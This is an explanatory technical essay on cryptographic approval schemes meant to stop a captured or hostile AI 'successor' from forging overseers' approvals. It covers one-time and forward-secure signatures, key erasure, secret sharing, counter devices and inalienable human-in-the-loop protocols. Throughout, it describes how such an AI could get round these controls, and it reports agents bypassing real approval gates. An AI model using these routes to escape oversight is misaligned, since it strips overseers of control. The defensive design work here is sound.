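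In base 16, much of this variation comes from the top digit of the checksum. The checksum of a 256-bit digest averages 480, or 1E0 in base 16, so its top digit is 1 about 80% of the time and 2 nearly all the rest. If both signed digests have checksums beginning with 1, the forger needs a digest with high digits and a fairly high checksum, even though high digits lower the checksum. If one checksum begins with 1 and the other with 2, which happens for about 32% of pairs, the one beginning with 2 usually has a very low second digit. Forging is then much easier because almost any checksum will do.

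On average, forging is harder than the old formula implies, but even with the strongest settings Fluhrer tested, it was usually within reach of a practical attacker, and only 1.4% of pairs required at least $2^{80}$ attempts. The forged approval can also name any action, because LMS and XMSS mix a random value into the digest, and the forger can keep the text fixed and try new random values until one works. When an honest signer picks that value, it protects her because nobody else can predict the digest she will sign, but a captured signing device gives no such protection.

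### A duty of the signer

A thief who takes the device has the whole private key (both secrets for every bit, or the start of every chain), while a forger working from two signatures has only part of it. The thief can keep signing different messages, as with an ordinary private key. A second signature exposes the key to forgery by outsiders, but this harms the key's owner and gives the thief no reason to stop.

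Ordinary verification accepts both signatures because both are valid. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026), an IETF guide to running these schemes, says that the verifier needs no memory but has to trust that the signer never used a key twice. To check for reuse, a verifier needs access to every signature the signer has issued, so that it can look for repeated leaf numbers. Public logs already provide this kind of record for website certificates.

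If the successor captures the overseers' signing device in June, only a verifier that has marked leaf three as used will reject new approvals signed with key three. The successor can also use key eight before the overseers do. The verifier then accepts the successor's approval and rejects the overseers' later one, so the overseers can at least see that something is wrong. If verifiers at two sites don't share a record of used keys, the successor can use key eight to approve one action at each site.

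Removing the five spent keys from the device would help. A Lamport signer could delete the 256 secrets she didn't reveal, along with any seed they came from, and nobody could then sign a different digest with that key. But NIST requires an LMS device to compute all the keys in a tree from one seed, which the device has to keep while any credential is unspent. Anyone with the seed can recompute keys one to five, so erasing spent keys one at a time requires a different design.

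If the successor has captured only the log, it has five signatures under five different keys. It can replay them, but they don't help it forge new ones. Twelve ordinary key pairs would protect just as well here, and they would not become forgeable if an overseer accidentally used one twice. The reason to choose one-time signatures is that their security depends only on the hash function, and no known quantum algorithm breaks good hash functions in practice.

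### Counters and backups

Because the scheme relies on the signer to avoid reusing a leaf, the signer's device must track which leaves it has used. The Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart, published specifications for XMSS in 2018 and LMS in 2019, and NIST approved both in 2020. In either scheme, the device stores the number of the next unused leaf, called the state of the key. Cooper and colleagues require the device to increase this number and save it in permanent memory before releasing the signature. A crash then wastes a credential at worst, as it does when a gateway marks an approval as used before acting on it.

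NIST's rules also allow only dedicated hardware with strong physical protection to create keys and sign. The hardware must never export a private key, even encrypted. Wiggers and colleagues likewise think that in many settings only purpose-built hardware can meet the requirements. On a normal computer, a cache may hold an old value of the counter, or a program may split into two copies that both use the same leaf. Cloning a virtual machine creates two signers with the same keys and count.

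A backup is dangerous for the same reason. Suppose the overseers back up the signing device in March, after two approvals. The device breaks in June, after five approvals, and they restore the March backup to a new one. The counter stands at two, so they sign their next three approvals with keys three, four and five, which they have already used. A verifier with a good record of used keys refuses all three, but one without such a record accepts them, and the log then contains two signatures under each of the three keys. If these are Winternitz keys, a successor that can read the log may be able to forge approvals without touching the device. If the successor can make the device fail, it may be able to cause this key reuse itself.

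Wiggers and colleagues go through several ways to avoid this. Two of them suit the overseers' twelve credentials.

One option is to assign each key in advance to a numbered object or a period of time. The overseers could give each month its own key, using leaf six for June, and abandon any key they don't use in its month. If the device breaks, they restore the keys on a new device and wait until the next month, whose key is certain to be unused. This relies on the device's clock, which must never run backwards.

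Wiggers and colleagues propose these periods to stop honest signers from using a key twice, but the verifier could enforce them too. A successor that captures the device in June could then get only one action approved per month, and if the overseers found out at the end of August, it would have used three credentials instead of seven. The overseers would have to recover the device and also tell the verifier to refuse leaves nine to twelve, because the successor could have signed approvals for those months while it had the keys. The verifier also needs a trustworthy clock of its own, or the successor could set the date ahead and use later months' credentials early.

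The other way is to divide the tree into sectors that share one root. Each sector has its own seed and can go on a separate device. With sixteen leaves and four devices, the overseers could put three credentials on each device and leave one leaf on each unused. No device needs a record of what the others have signed, so there is no shared counter that could go wrong. A successor that captures one device gets at most the keys in that sector. This limits the damage from theft as well as mistakes, provided that the devices don't share an administrator.

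The guide also describes a reserve in case every device fails. The overseers create extra trees, have the top tree sign their roots, export the seeds to a backup medium, and delete them from the device. After a disaster, they load one seed into new hardware and delete it from the backup. This protects against hardware failure, but anyone who finds a stored seed first gets all its unused credentials. A successor that reaches the backup medium can load the seed into its own software, where no counter prevents it from reusing the one-time keys.

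NIST's ban on exporting keys makes backups hard, and companies have complained. Moody's *Update on SP 800-208*, posted to a NIST mailing list in November 2024, announced that the agency planned to allow export with safeguards. NIST's project page *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, last updated in April 2025, says the revision is under way. In September 2026, Wiggers and colleagues still described the 2020 rules, with the ban in place.

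Engineers who replied to Moody disagreed about whether to make export easier. Sebastien Riou of PQShield suggested splitting the secret seed from the counter, so that owners could back up the seed like any other key and protect the counter separately. Simo Sorce of Red Hat objected that a seed without its counter is easier to reuse by mistake. He preferred to give each device its own block of leaves and accept the loss of a block if a device fails. Sorce's objection is stronger for overseers who worry about capture, because Riou's design would put copies of the seed, which is all a thief needs, in more places.

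These schemes are mature, but people use them for few jobs, mainly signing firmware, the built-in software of devices that may stay in service for decades and can't easily switch to a new scheme. A manufacturer signs a limited number of updates in a controlled room, much as overseers would sign twelve approvals a year. But the designers had in mind signers who mostly have to guard against outsiders and their own mistakes, while the overseers also have to guard against the successor, which may control the room where they sign.

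### Hash-based signatures without a counter

In the same mailing-list thread, Sorce and Mike Ounsworth asked why anyone should improve LMS when NIST had already standardised SLH-DSA, a stateless hash-based scheme. Jeff Andersen of Google answered that the US National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms does not include SLH-DSA. NIST published SLH-DSA in August 2024 as FIPS 205, and Wiggers and colleagues recommend a stateless hash-based scheme for most applications.

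SLH-DSA avoids the counter by having an enormous number of keys at the bottom of its tree. It chooses one by hashing the message with a random value, and two messages rarely get the same key. Each of these keys can also safely sign a few messages, so an occasional repeat does no harm. Higher up, Winternitz keys sign the roots of lower trees. The seed determines those roots, so each Winternitz key signs the same value every time. Fluhrer notes that a Winternitz key would sign two different values only if a fault disturbed the computation, for example one caused deliberately by an attacker.

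If the overseers restore their March backup on an SLH-DSA device, the key is not weakened, because it has no counter to fall behind and further signatures don't help a forger. But this is only true because the key is reusable. The scheme is meant to stay secure for up to $2^{64}$ signatures under one key, so a successor that steals the key can sign as many approvals as it wants.

The overseers could still use SLH-DSA for single-use approvals by creating twelve separate key pairs and having the verifier cross off each public key after its first use. The signatures would be longer, at least 7,856 bytes each, but that hardly matters for twelve approvals a year. An accidental second signature would no longer let outsiders forge a third, but the change would make no difference against a successor that has the signing device.

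## Erasing signing keys before capture

If a signing device erases its five spent keys before a later AI system takes it in June, that system can't use them to sign again or to backdate an approval to May. A signature scheme has forward security if someone who steals today's key can't forge signatures with earlier dates.

### A fixed public key and a changing secret

In *Two Remarks on Public Key Cryptology*, Anderson (2002) recounts proposing forward-secure signatures in a 1997 talk. A year earlier, Adam Back had suggested an encryption system whose owner regularly computes a new private key from the old one, then destroys the old one. Anderson applied this idea to signatures because he wanted a single public key to stay the same while the private key changed. Signers could already switch to a new key every month, but everyone who checked their signatures then needed a trustworthy list of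 short-lived public keys.

The step from one secret to the next has to be one-way, and the simplest example is a hash function. The device starts with a random secret $k_1$. At the end of each month it computes $k_{j+1} = H(k_j)$ and erases $k_j$. A thief who finds $k_6$ can compute $k_7$ to $k_{12}$ but not $k_5$. Anderson describes encrypting stored private keys with the secrets in such a chain. A chain would also let a hash-based signing device permanently erase its used keys, which it can't do if it computes them all from one fixed seed.

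*A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) defined forward security precisely and proved that a scheme has it. The attacker in the definition can obtain signatures in every period, then chooses when to break in and take the current key. The scheme is forward-secure if this attacker has only a negligible chance of signing a new message for an earlier period.

Their scheme uses squaring as the one-way step. The signer multiplies two large primes to get $N$ and picks a random secret $S_0$. At the start of period $j$ she computes

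$$S_j = S_{j-1}^2 \bmod N,$$

the remainder after dividing the square by $N$, and erases $S_{j-1}$. For twelve periods, the public key contains $U = S_0^{2^{13}} \bmod N$, which is $S_0$ squared thirteen times. With the toy values $N = 77$, $S_0 = 3$ and three periods, the sequence is

$$3 \to 9 \to 4 \to 16 \to 25.$$

The keys for the three periods are 9, 4 and 16, and the public value is 25. A thief who breaks in during the second period gets 4 and can square it to get 16. To recover 9, the thief has to take a square root modulo 77. That is easy for 77, but for a large $N$ it is as hard as finding the two primes. The signer must destroy the primes after setup, because anyone who has them can take square roots. Anderson's version required this too.

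A real key has several such secrets, $S_{1,j}, S_{2,j}$ and so on, each with its own public value $U_i$. To sign a message $m$ in period $j$, the signer picks a random $R$ and computes

$$Y = R^{2^{13-j}}, \qquad c = H(j, Y, m), \qquad Z = R \prod_{c_i = 1} S_{i,j} \pmod N.$$

The bits of $c$ determine which secrets go into the product. The verifier receives $j$, $Y$ and $Z$, recomputes $c$, and checks that

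$$Z^{2^{13-j}} = Y \prod_{c_i = 1} U_i \pmod N.$$

This works because squaring $S_{i,j}$ another $13 - j$ times gives $U_i$. The period number appears in both the hash and the exponent, so a thief can't relabel a June signature as a May one.

The security proof assumes that factoring is hard and treats the hash as an ideal random function. A large quantum computer could factor $N$, so overseers would now choose another scheme. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) describes a tree construction that makes other signature schemes forward-secure, including the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. The signer's stored state grows only logarithmically with the number of periods. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) removed the need to fix that number in advance, although overseers who want to limit approvals may prefer to fix it.

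### Twelve certified keys

With only twelve credentials, ordinary signatures are enough. In January the overseers create a root key pair and twelve monthly key pairs. They use the root key to sign twelve certificates, each naming a month and giving that month's public key. The verifier stores only the root public key. To approve an action in April, an overseer signs with April's private key and attaches April's public key and certificate. The device then erases the private key, or erases it at the end of the month if she approves nothing in April.

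Suppose the successor takes the device on 1 June. The keys for January to May have been erased, so it can replay the five old approvals but can't sign anything new for those months. The overseers' real approvals therefore remain credible. With an ordinary key, a theft casts doubt on every earlier signature. A signer might even leak her own key to disown a document, a problem that *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* mentions.

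The successor can still sign for every month from June to December, because those seven keys are on the device. The squaring scheme has the same weakness, since a thief can keep squaring to derive the later keys. A verifier that enforces the months by its own clock would only slow the thief down.

Anderson accepted that his schemes mainly protect earlier periods from forged signatures, and suggested keeping keys for future periods in offline storage. If the overseers load one key onto the device each month, a successor that takes the device in June gets one approval instead of seven. Cryptographers later designed schemes around this split, in which a physically secure device holds a master secret and helps the everyday device derive each period's key, while the public key stays the same. In some versions, a thief who takes both devices' secrets at once can sign for later periods but not for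 earlier ones.

### Destroying the root key

A stolen root private key is more dangerous than all twelve stolen monthly keys, because the thief can use it to certify additional keys. The overseers should therefore destroy it as soon as they have signed the twelve certificates. After that, the successor can't create a new credential that the verifier will accept, even if it captures the computer that issued the original twelve. The verifier will then accept at most twelve approvals that year, provided it refuses a second approval under the same key. Alternatively, a Merkle root can fix the set of keys without a root private key.

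The cap reduces the overseers' flexibility. If emergencies use up all twelve credentials by September, nobody can issue another. If the device breaks, nobody can certify replacement keys. The overseers also can't use the root key to cancel stolen credentials, unless they signed cancellation notices in advance and stored them somewhere safe. To issue credentials for the next year, they have to install a new root public key in the verifier. Anyone who can install one can also get around the cap, so the overseers have to guard the installation procedure as carefully as they would have guarded the old root key.

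The overseers could go further and sign complete approvals in January, then destroy every private key. The successor could then present approvals only for actions the overseers had chosen, though if it found the stored approvals, it could choose when to use them. This might suit a few foreseeable actions, such as shutting down a particular cluster. It wouldn't work for transferring a model that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can compute the digest of its weights in January.

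### Copies that survive

All of this assumes that an erased key is really gone, although the overseers can't prove that nobody has a copy. (Morimae, Poremba and Yamakawa, in *Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures*, propose a quantum key whose holder can prove having given it up.)

Backups are the most ordinary way for a copy of an erased key to survive. If the overseers backed up the device in March, after two approvals, the backup contains keys three to twelve. A successor that finds it in June, after three more approvals, gets three spent keys as well as the seven unspent ones, even if the device erased every key on schedule. Forward security protects only the keys that were erased before the oldest surviving copy was made.

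A computer's working memory can also keep a key after the power goes off. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested this on six machines in *Lest We Remember* (2008). At normal temperatures, the data took 2.5 to 35 seconds to disappear completely. When the researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C with an upturned can of air duster, usually fewer than 1% of the bits decayed in ten minutes. They could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES encryption key within seconds even after 10% of the bits had decayed, because programs often keep other values computed from the key in memory.

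In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker doesn't cool the memory but just restarts the machine with a tiny program that saves whatever is still there. A successor that controls how the machine starts might be able to do this without anyone touching the chips. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey, still treats such attacks as a concern for modern systems. Many designers now keep secrets in memory on the processor chip itself, but *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) describes an attack called Voltboot that recovers data from that memory too. A device should therefore overwrite a key immediately after using it rather than rely on a loss of power to erase it.

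Overwriting works poorly on flash storage, such as solid-state drives and USB sticks, because the drive writes the new data elsewhere and leaves the old data in place until it clears a whole block. For *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues took drives apart and read the chips directly, using equipment that cost $1,000. After saving 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 leftover copies of some of the files. No method of overwriting a single file worked reliably, and one left as much as 75% of the contents on a solid-state drive. Built-in commands for erasing a whole drive did better, but one of the twelve drives reported success with all its data still intact.

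Those drives are old, but *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) recovered user data from 75 of 614 low-cost USB sticks sold as new. The cause was probably careless reuse of chips more than any limit of the technology, but a buyer could not have told from the outside which sticks held old data.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's guide to erasing storage, distinguishes three levels. Clearing a device removes data from everything the user can address, which stops someone who reads it through the normal interface. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a state-of-the-art laboratory while leaving the device potentially usable. Destroying meets the same standard and leaves the device unable to store data. The July 2025 draft, which NIST finalised that September, warns that overwriting can miss spare flash cells and that using a drive's own erase command means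 trusting the vendor. It recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, while burning and melting remain acceptable.

The draft also covers a faster method, in which the owner encrypts the data and later erases only the encryption key. It warns against relying on this method if a backup or an escrow agent may hold a copy of that key. Encrypting a signing key therefore mostly replaces the problem of erasing the signing key with the problem of erasing the encryption key and any copies of it.

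NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Overseers have to choose that level for a future AI system that may have better laboratory techniques than anyone has today. Melting a device is therefore safer than purging it and keeping it.

### What witnesses can confirm

Witnesses can make erasure more credible. The overseers might have several parties who don't trust one another watch them destroy the root key. But the witnesses can confirm only what happened to the device in front of them, and someone may have copied the key beforehand, so they need to watch from the moment the key is created.

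In a strict version, the witnesses choose one of several identical computers at random, remove its storage and network hardware, and start it from a disc that each of them has checked. They watch the computer create the root key and sign the twelve certificates, then watch the computer being melted before anyone leaves. If the signing device has already created the monthly keys and supplies only their public halves, no secret has to leave the room.

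The certificates do have to leave, and malicious software could hide parts of the root key in the random values that many signature schemes use. The witnesses therefore have to trust the software, which an AI system may have written. A signature scheme without random values closes this channel, if the witnesses can check that the software follows it.

### Splitting the key

Secret sharing makes a surviving copy less dangerous by dividing the key among several custodians. *Proactive Secret Sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, builds on a scheme by Adi Shamir. To share a secret $x$, a dealer picks a random polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ with $f(0) = x$ and gives custodian $i$ the share $f(i)$, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime. Any $k + 1$ shares determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, while $k$ shares reveal nothing about it.

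For example, the secret 7 can be split among three custodians using the line $f(z) = 7 + 3z$ modulo the prime 11. Their shares are $f(1) = 10$, $f(2) = 2$ and $f(3) = 5$. Any two shares determine the line, and therefore the secret $f(0)$. A thief who has only the first share learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is exactly one line through that point.

Custodians can also sign jointly with their shares without assembling the key, which is useful for the root key. Suppose that five parties create it together, so that nobody ever holds it whole, and that all five must take part in signing the certificates. Each then destroys their share. The root key survives only if all five shares do. If each party independently had a one in ten chance of failing to erase their share, all five shares would survive in one of every 100,000 ceremonies on average. Any party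 could block the signing by refusing to take part, but the others could start again with a new key and a replacement party.

The unspent monthly keys have to last longer, so the overseers might let any three of five custodians sign. The risk is that a successor could steal the three shares one at a time over several months. Herzberg and colleagues address this by having the custodians renew their shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. In the toy example, they add the line $4z$, which is zero at $z = 0$:

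| Custodian | Old share | Added | New share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line $7 + 7z$, so the secret is still 7. A thief who combines the first custodian's old share with the second custodian's new one has the values 10 and 10 and would wrongly conclude that the secret is 10. In the full protocol, every custodian contributes a random polynomial that is zero at $z = 0$, and each new share is the old one plus all the contributions.

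A thief now needs $k + 1$ shares from the same period. If a secret lasts five years, weekly renewal cuts the time for collecting them to one week. The protocol requires $k$ to be less than half the number of custodians, so with five custodians the thief needs at most three shares. A break-in during a renewal counts towards both the old period and the new one.

Renewing key shares also depends on erasure. *Pivot* (2026), which describes a related system, points out that if servers keep their old shares on disk, a thief who breaks into one server per period can eventually collect enough shares from the same past period. Each server should erase its old share only after the group has accepted the new ones, because a failed renewal could otherwise destroy the key.

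Frequent renewal also creates more old shares to erase. If each custodian fails to erase one share in ten, the chance that at least three of the five shares from a given period survive is about 0.9%. Over 52 weekly renewals, with independent failures, the chance of this happening at least once is about 36%. With twelve monthly renewals it is about 10%, but the successor then has a month to break into three servers. Better erasure reduces the risk much more than a different schedule does. If each custodian fails to erase only one share in a hundred, the risk over 52 renewals falls to about 0.05%.

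Herzberg and colleagues also assume that the system's managers can remove an intruder by rebooting a server and installing correct programs. This assumption is reasonable for a hacker who breaks into one machine at a time. But a successor that has captured the management software could stay on all five servers through every renewal and read the new shares as the servers compute them.

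## Devices that refuse a second use

A successor that controls every server can read any key that their software can read. The overseers can protect a key by storing it in a separate chip that signs messages on request but has no command to reveal the key. If the chip also counts its signatures and stops at twelve, the limit on approvals no longer depends on the servers being secure.

### One message for each count

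*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) introduces a small device, called a trinket, that contains little more than a private key and a counter. The trinket can plug into an ordinary computer by USB. Its counter starts at zero and only goes up.

To get a signature, the user sends the trinket the hash $h$ of a message and a new count $c'$. If the counter stands at $c$, the trinket checks that $c'$ is not lower than $c$. It then signs the statement

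$$(I, i, c, c', h),$$

where $I$ identifies the trinket and $i$ the counter. It raises the counter to $c'$ before it hands over the signature.

In June the counter in the overseers' trinket stands at 5. Their sixth approval is a signed statement that the counter moved from 5 to 6 for the action with hash $h$. The trinket can't sign a different action for that same step, even if the successor has full control of the computer, because the counter never returns to 5. The verifier enforces the yearly limit by accepting only statements that raise the counter by one, to no more than 12.

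Unlike a stolen one-time signing key, a trinket can't approve different actions at two sites under the same count. Each site must still keep a record to stop replay, but that record is now only the highest count seen so far.

The trinket can also help a verifier that has lost its record. If the user asks for the current count instead of a higher one, the trinket signs a statement in which $c = c'$ and does not change the counter. A verifier running on the March backup, whose record stops at two, could send a random number as the message, and the signed reply would show that the trinket had already reached five.

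A user can also skip counts. A successor could move the counter from 5 straight to 12 and leave the overseers with no approvals. But overseers who suspected a takeover and still had the trinket could do the same, so that nobody could use the seven remaining credentials.

Levin and colleagues list four ways in which a trinket could sign two messages for the same count: the counter goes down, the cryptography breaks, two counters share an identity, or two trinkets share an identity. To prevent the third, the trinket numbers its counters in order of creation and never reuses a number, so nobody can reset a counter by deleting it and making a new one. Preventing the fourth depends on the manufacturer, which certifies each trinket's public key.

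They also considered someone who cuts the power after the trinket stores a signature but before it raises the counter. When the trinket restarts, it deletes any stored signature for a count it hasn't reached. On the smartcards they used, a public-key signature took about 230 milliseconds. That was slow for the network protocols they had in mind, but it hardly matters for twelve approvals a year.

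### What a trusted platform module lacks

Many PCs already have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip or protected firmware that stores keys and counters. Arthur, Challener and Goldman explain in *NV Indexes* that a TPM's counters can only go up. A new counter starts from the highest value that any counter on that TPM has ever had, including deleted ones. The owner can create a key that works only while a counter holds a certain value, so raising the counter disables the key.

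A TPM can also store a row of 64 bits that users can set but never clear. The overseers could assign one bit to each of the twelve credentials and make each key work only while its bit is clear. Deleting the row and creating a blank one wouldn't let a successor reuse the keys, because each key's rule refers to the row by a hash that covers who may write to it and whether anyone has done so. If the successor names itself as the writer, the hash changes and the keys stop working. If it keeps the overseers as the writer, it can't write to the new row, and the TPM doesn't let a key's rule use a row that nobody has written to.

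These features don't make a key single-use, because signing and raising the counter are separate commands, whereas a trinket does both in one step. A successor that controls the computer and has any password the key requires could sign a hundred actions with key six without ever sending the command that disables it.

A TPM is more useful on the verifier's side. Each time the verifier marks an approval as spent, it can increment a counter in the TPM and write the new value into its own record. If someone restores a March copy of that record in June, its value will be lower than the TPM's, and the verifier can stop accepting approvals until a human has investigated.

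### Programs that run only once

A trinket uses its private key for every signature, and an attacker may be able to work out the key from the time or power the chip uses (a side-channel attack). *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) proposed a device that does no cryptography.

A one-time memory holds two secrets, $k_0$ and $k_1$, and a flag that starts at 0. When the user asks for secret $b$, the device checks that the flag is 0, sets it to 1 and outputs $k_b$. After that it returns only an error and never accesses the other secret. Its security therefore assumes that nobody can reset the flag or read a secret the device hasn't accessed. The secret it does access can leak without harm, since the user receives it anyway.

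Such memories would turn Lamport's scheme into a true single-use credential. The overseers could use a separate memory for each bit of the digest and store that bit's two secrets in it. To sign, an overseer reads one secret from each of the 256 memories, which destroys the 256 she didn't choose. A successor that took the memories afterwards couldn't sign anything else with them, but one that took them before she signed could sign one message. Twelve credentials would need 3,072 memories, and whoever filled them would have to erase every other copy of the secrets.

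Goldwasser and colleagues use the memories to make any program run only once. Their method builds on Andrew Yao's garbled circuits. A circuit is a program written as a network of simple gates. Garbling lets someone run the circuit on one input without learning what it would output for other inputs.

A single AND gate shows the idea. It takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. The maker picks two random keys for each input, $A_0$ and $A_1$ for $a$ and $B_0$ and $B_1$ for $b$. Two more keys, $C_0$ and $C_1$, stand for the possible outputs. The maker then encrypts the correct output key under each pair of input keys:

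| $a$ | $b$ | Contents of the entry | Keys needed to open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $C_0$ | $A_0$ and $B_0$ |
| 0 | 1 | $C_0$ | $A_0$ and $B_1$ |
| 1 | 0 | $C_0$ | $A_1$ and $B_0$ |
| 1 | 1 | $C_1$ | $A_1$ and $B_1$ |

The maker shuffles the four encrypted entries and hands them over without the labels. One memory holds $A_0$ and $A_1$, and another holds $B_0$ and $B_1$. To compute 1 AND 0, the user reads $A_1$ and $B_0$, which together decrypt one entry, containing $C_0$. The user can't decrypt the other three because each needs $A_0$ or $B_1$, which the memories will no longer release.

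In a larger circuit, $C_0$ serves as an input key for the next gate. For the final outputs only, the maker reveals which keys mean 0 and which mean 1. The encrypted gates are ordinary data that anyone can copy, but a copy is useless without a second set of input keys. A program with $n$ bits of input needs only $n$ memories, however long it runs, but its encrypted part grows with the running time.

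The usual security proof for garbled circuits assumes that the user chooses the whole input before seeing the circuit. But a thief could study the circuit and read the memories one at a time, choosing each bit based on what the earlier reads revealed. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore have every memory release an extra random bit, whichever secret the user requests. The user needs all of these bits to unmask the result, so they learn nothing about it until they have chosen the whole input.

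One-time programs also limit what a stolen credential can authorize. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine Alice going on holiday and leaving her assistant Bob programs that sign only messages dated September 2008. The overseers could similarly build programs that each sign only one server restart. A successor that captured seven of them could authorize seven restarts but not a transfer of model weights.

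Cryptography Engineering's *One-Time Programs* (2022) notes that the devices these designs require don't exist, though they would be much simpler than a smartcard. It describes an attempt to build one-time programs from hardware already found in phones and cloud services.

### Proving that a human approved

A trinket signs whatever the computer sends it. If the successor captures that computer in June, it can get seven approvals unless each signature also requires something software can't do, such as pressing a physical button. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) sets out exactly what such an arrangement needs. The name stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning human approval that an AI agent can't take over.

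The model has a human, a service that checks approvals (the verifier), and a computing platform that connects the two and that the agent may fully control. A protocol must have two properties. Completeness means that the service accepts a message if the human approves it and everyone follows the protocol. Approval-binding means that the agent can't get the service to accept any message that the human didn't see and approve.

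They prove that no protocol has both properties if these three are the only parties. The human starts with no secrets, and everything she sends or receives passes through the platform. The agent can therefore run a simulated human inside the platform, show it the request and have it approve. The service receives exactly the messages it would have received from the real human, so by completeness it must accept them, although the real human never saw the request.

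A password agreed in person beforehand would fall outside the theorem, since the human would start with a secret. It wouldn't help much in practice, because the overseer would have to type it into the captured platform, which could attach it to a different action and keep it for later.

This weakness also exists in practice. Breckenridge and colleagues found that AI agents could get around existing approval gates in a digital wallet, an online shop and a coding tool.

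The remedy is to add a fourth party, usually a device, that the agent doesn't control. The device needs a protected link to the overseer and another to the service. A link can be protected in either direction. For example, the device might show the overseer an action and a random code on a screen that the agent can't read. If she approves, she types the code into the captured computer, and the device signs the action only if it receives the right code. Alternatively, she can press a button that software can't operate, as long as the device itself shows her what she is approving.

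Many devices that people already trust lack one of the two links. A security key without a screen has a good link to the service, but the captured computer controls what the key signs when the user touches it.

### Why the device must vouch for its key

The link to the service usually depends on attestation, a signed statement about where a key came from. When the overseers register a device, its public key passes through the platform. Without attestation, a successor that controls the platform could replace that key with its own, and the verifier couldn't detect the change. With attestation, a certificate that traces back to the manufacturer confirms that the device generated the key internally and shows whether the key can be exported.

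Export matters because the human may not follow the rules. An overseer who is tired of approving requests might copy her key and give it to an AI agent, and a successor might trick her into doing so. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol weak if it works only with an honest human, and strong if it works even when the human tries to delegate. Under a strong protocol she can still approve something harmful, but she can't blame the agent for it afterwards. Their assessment of some common devices looks like this:

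| Device | Main limitation | Has both properties? |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | The agent may be able to read the messages | No |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | The agent can copy the secret during setup | No |
| Security key without a screen | The captured computer chooses what the user approves | No |
| Bank's card reader with a keypad | The user can leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN | Only with an honest human |
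| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | The user needs dedicated hardware | Yes, even if the human tries to delegate |

The Countersign prototype runs on phones and on Ledger wallets, small devices that people buy to protect cryptocurrency keys. The Android version creates its signing key in the phone's secure hardware, which uses the key only after a fingerprint or similar check. The sensor reports directly to that hardware, so an agent can't fake the check by simulating taps on the screen. At registration, the service checks a certificate from Google that confirms all this. With every approval, the service also gets a new report from Google on whether the phone's operating system has been modified.

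Apple offers no such report, so the iPhone version relies on nobody having tampered with the operating system. The Ledger version depends on less software, because its secure chip controls the screen and checks the buttons itself. All three versions worked from start to finish on real devices. The service takes about 1,000 lines of code, and each app takes about 150.

Countersign, however, has no counter. Breckenridge and colleagues leave replay out of their definition and suggest adding a nonce to the message where replay matters. A verifier could meet their definition and still carry out the same approval twice. Countersign also doesn't limit how many actions an overseer can approve. A hardware wallet app with a trinket's counter would combine the two protections, but the verifier would still need its record of the highest count.

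Attestation also shows only that a key is in a genuine device, not whose device it is. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that someone has established this, for example by registering the device before the agent took over the platform. In the example, the overseers should register their devices in January and then close registration. But Countersign deliberately offers no way to back up a key, so an overseer who loses her phone has to register a new one. Whoever controls registration can therefore issue new credentials, and a new trinket would start again from zero.

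### What can go wrong with the hardware

All of these devices depend on an honest manufacturer. A successor that obtained the manufacturer's root key could use it to certify keys it had made in software, which it could copy. On phones, the root belongs to Google or Apple, whose servers must be online to issue attestations. Ledger uses its root only when it prepares a device, which leaves fewer opportunities for misuse. The overseers could require signatures from two devices by different manufacturers, so that one stolen root wouldn't be enough to forge an approval.

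Mistakes can have the same effect as dishonesty. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) disclosed a flaw that lets an attacker falsify attestations. The flaw is in the TPM reference code that the group publishes and vendors adapt for their products. The attacker needs extensive privileges on the machine, but a successor that has captured it would have them.

A second advisory from the Trusted Computing Group describes a side channel in the same code. By timing the TPM's responses, an attacker who knows a key's private half could obtain credentials that present the key as protected by the TPM. A verifier would then trust a key that no hardware protects. The patch suggested in the Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) greatly reduces the timing differences but doesn't eliminate them. In 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre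 that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, had already urged users to update their firmware because of another flaw in the TPM reference code.

Sarvepalli (2026) likewise recommends installing updates to fix the latest flaws. But updates also create a risk for the overseers, because a successor that could sign new firmware might install a version that exports the key or lowers the counter. Blocking updates leaves known flaws in place, and even legitimate updates can be slow. TechSpot reported that corrected TPM code had been available for months before the chipmaker AMD published its bulletin.

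Checking that an update has arrived is also hard. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) says that attestation can help prove a patch has reached a machine, but that engineers need extra caution when the patch fixes the TPM itself. A faulty TPM might falsely report that it is up to date. With only twelve approvals a year, the overseers could avoid remote updates by using a very simple device and replacing it by hand every January.

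Phones have a further weakness, because attestation describes a device only at one moment. If the successor breaks into an Android phone's operating system while it is running, the attestation reports may still show no tampering until the phone restarts. On an iPhone, the service gets no new attestation after registration. The secure hardware would still require a fingerprint for each signature, but the successor could change what the overseer sees before she gives her fingerprint.

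Someone also has to keep the successor away from the device. A laboratory might extract a key by opening the chip or measuring it closely, and the successor could spend years on a device it had taken. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that agents can't physically operate devices, but a robot or a human helper could press the buttons on a Ledger wallet. Countersign's fingerprint check makes this harder on a phone, but the wallet is better protected against compromised software. The overseers could lock the wallet in a safe between approvals, though this wouldn't help if the successor persuaded or threatened the person who opens it.

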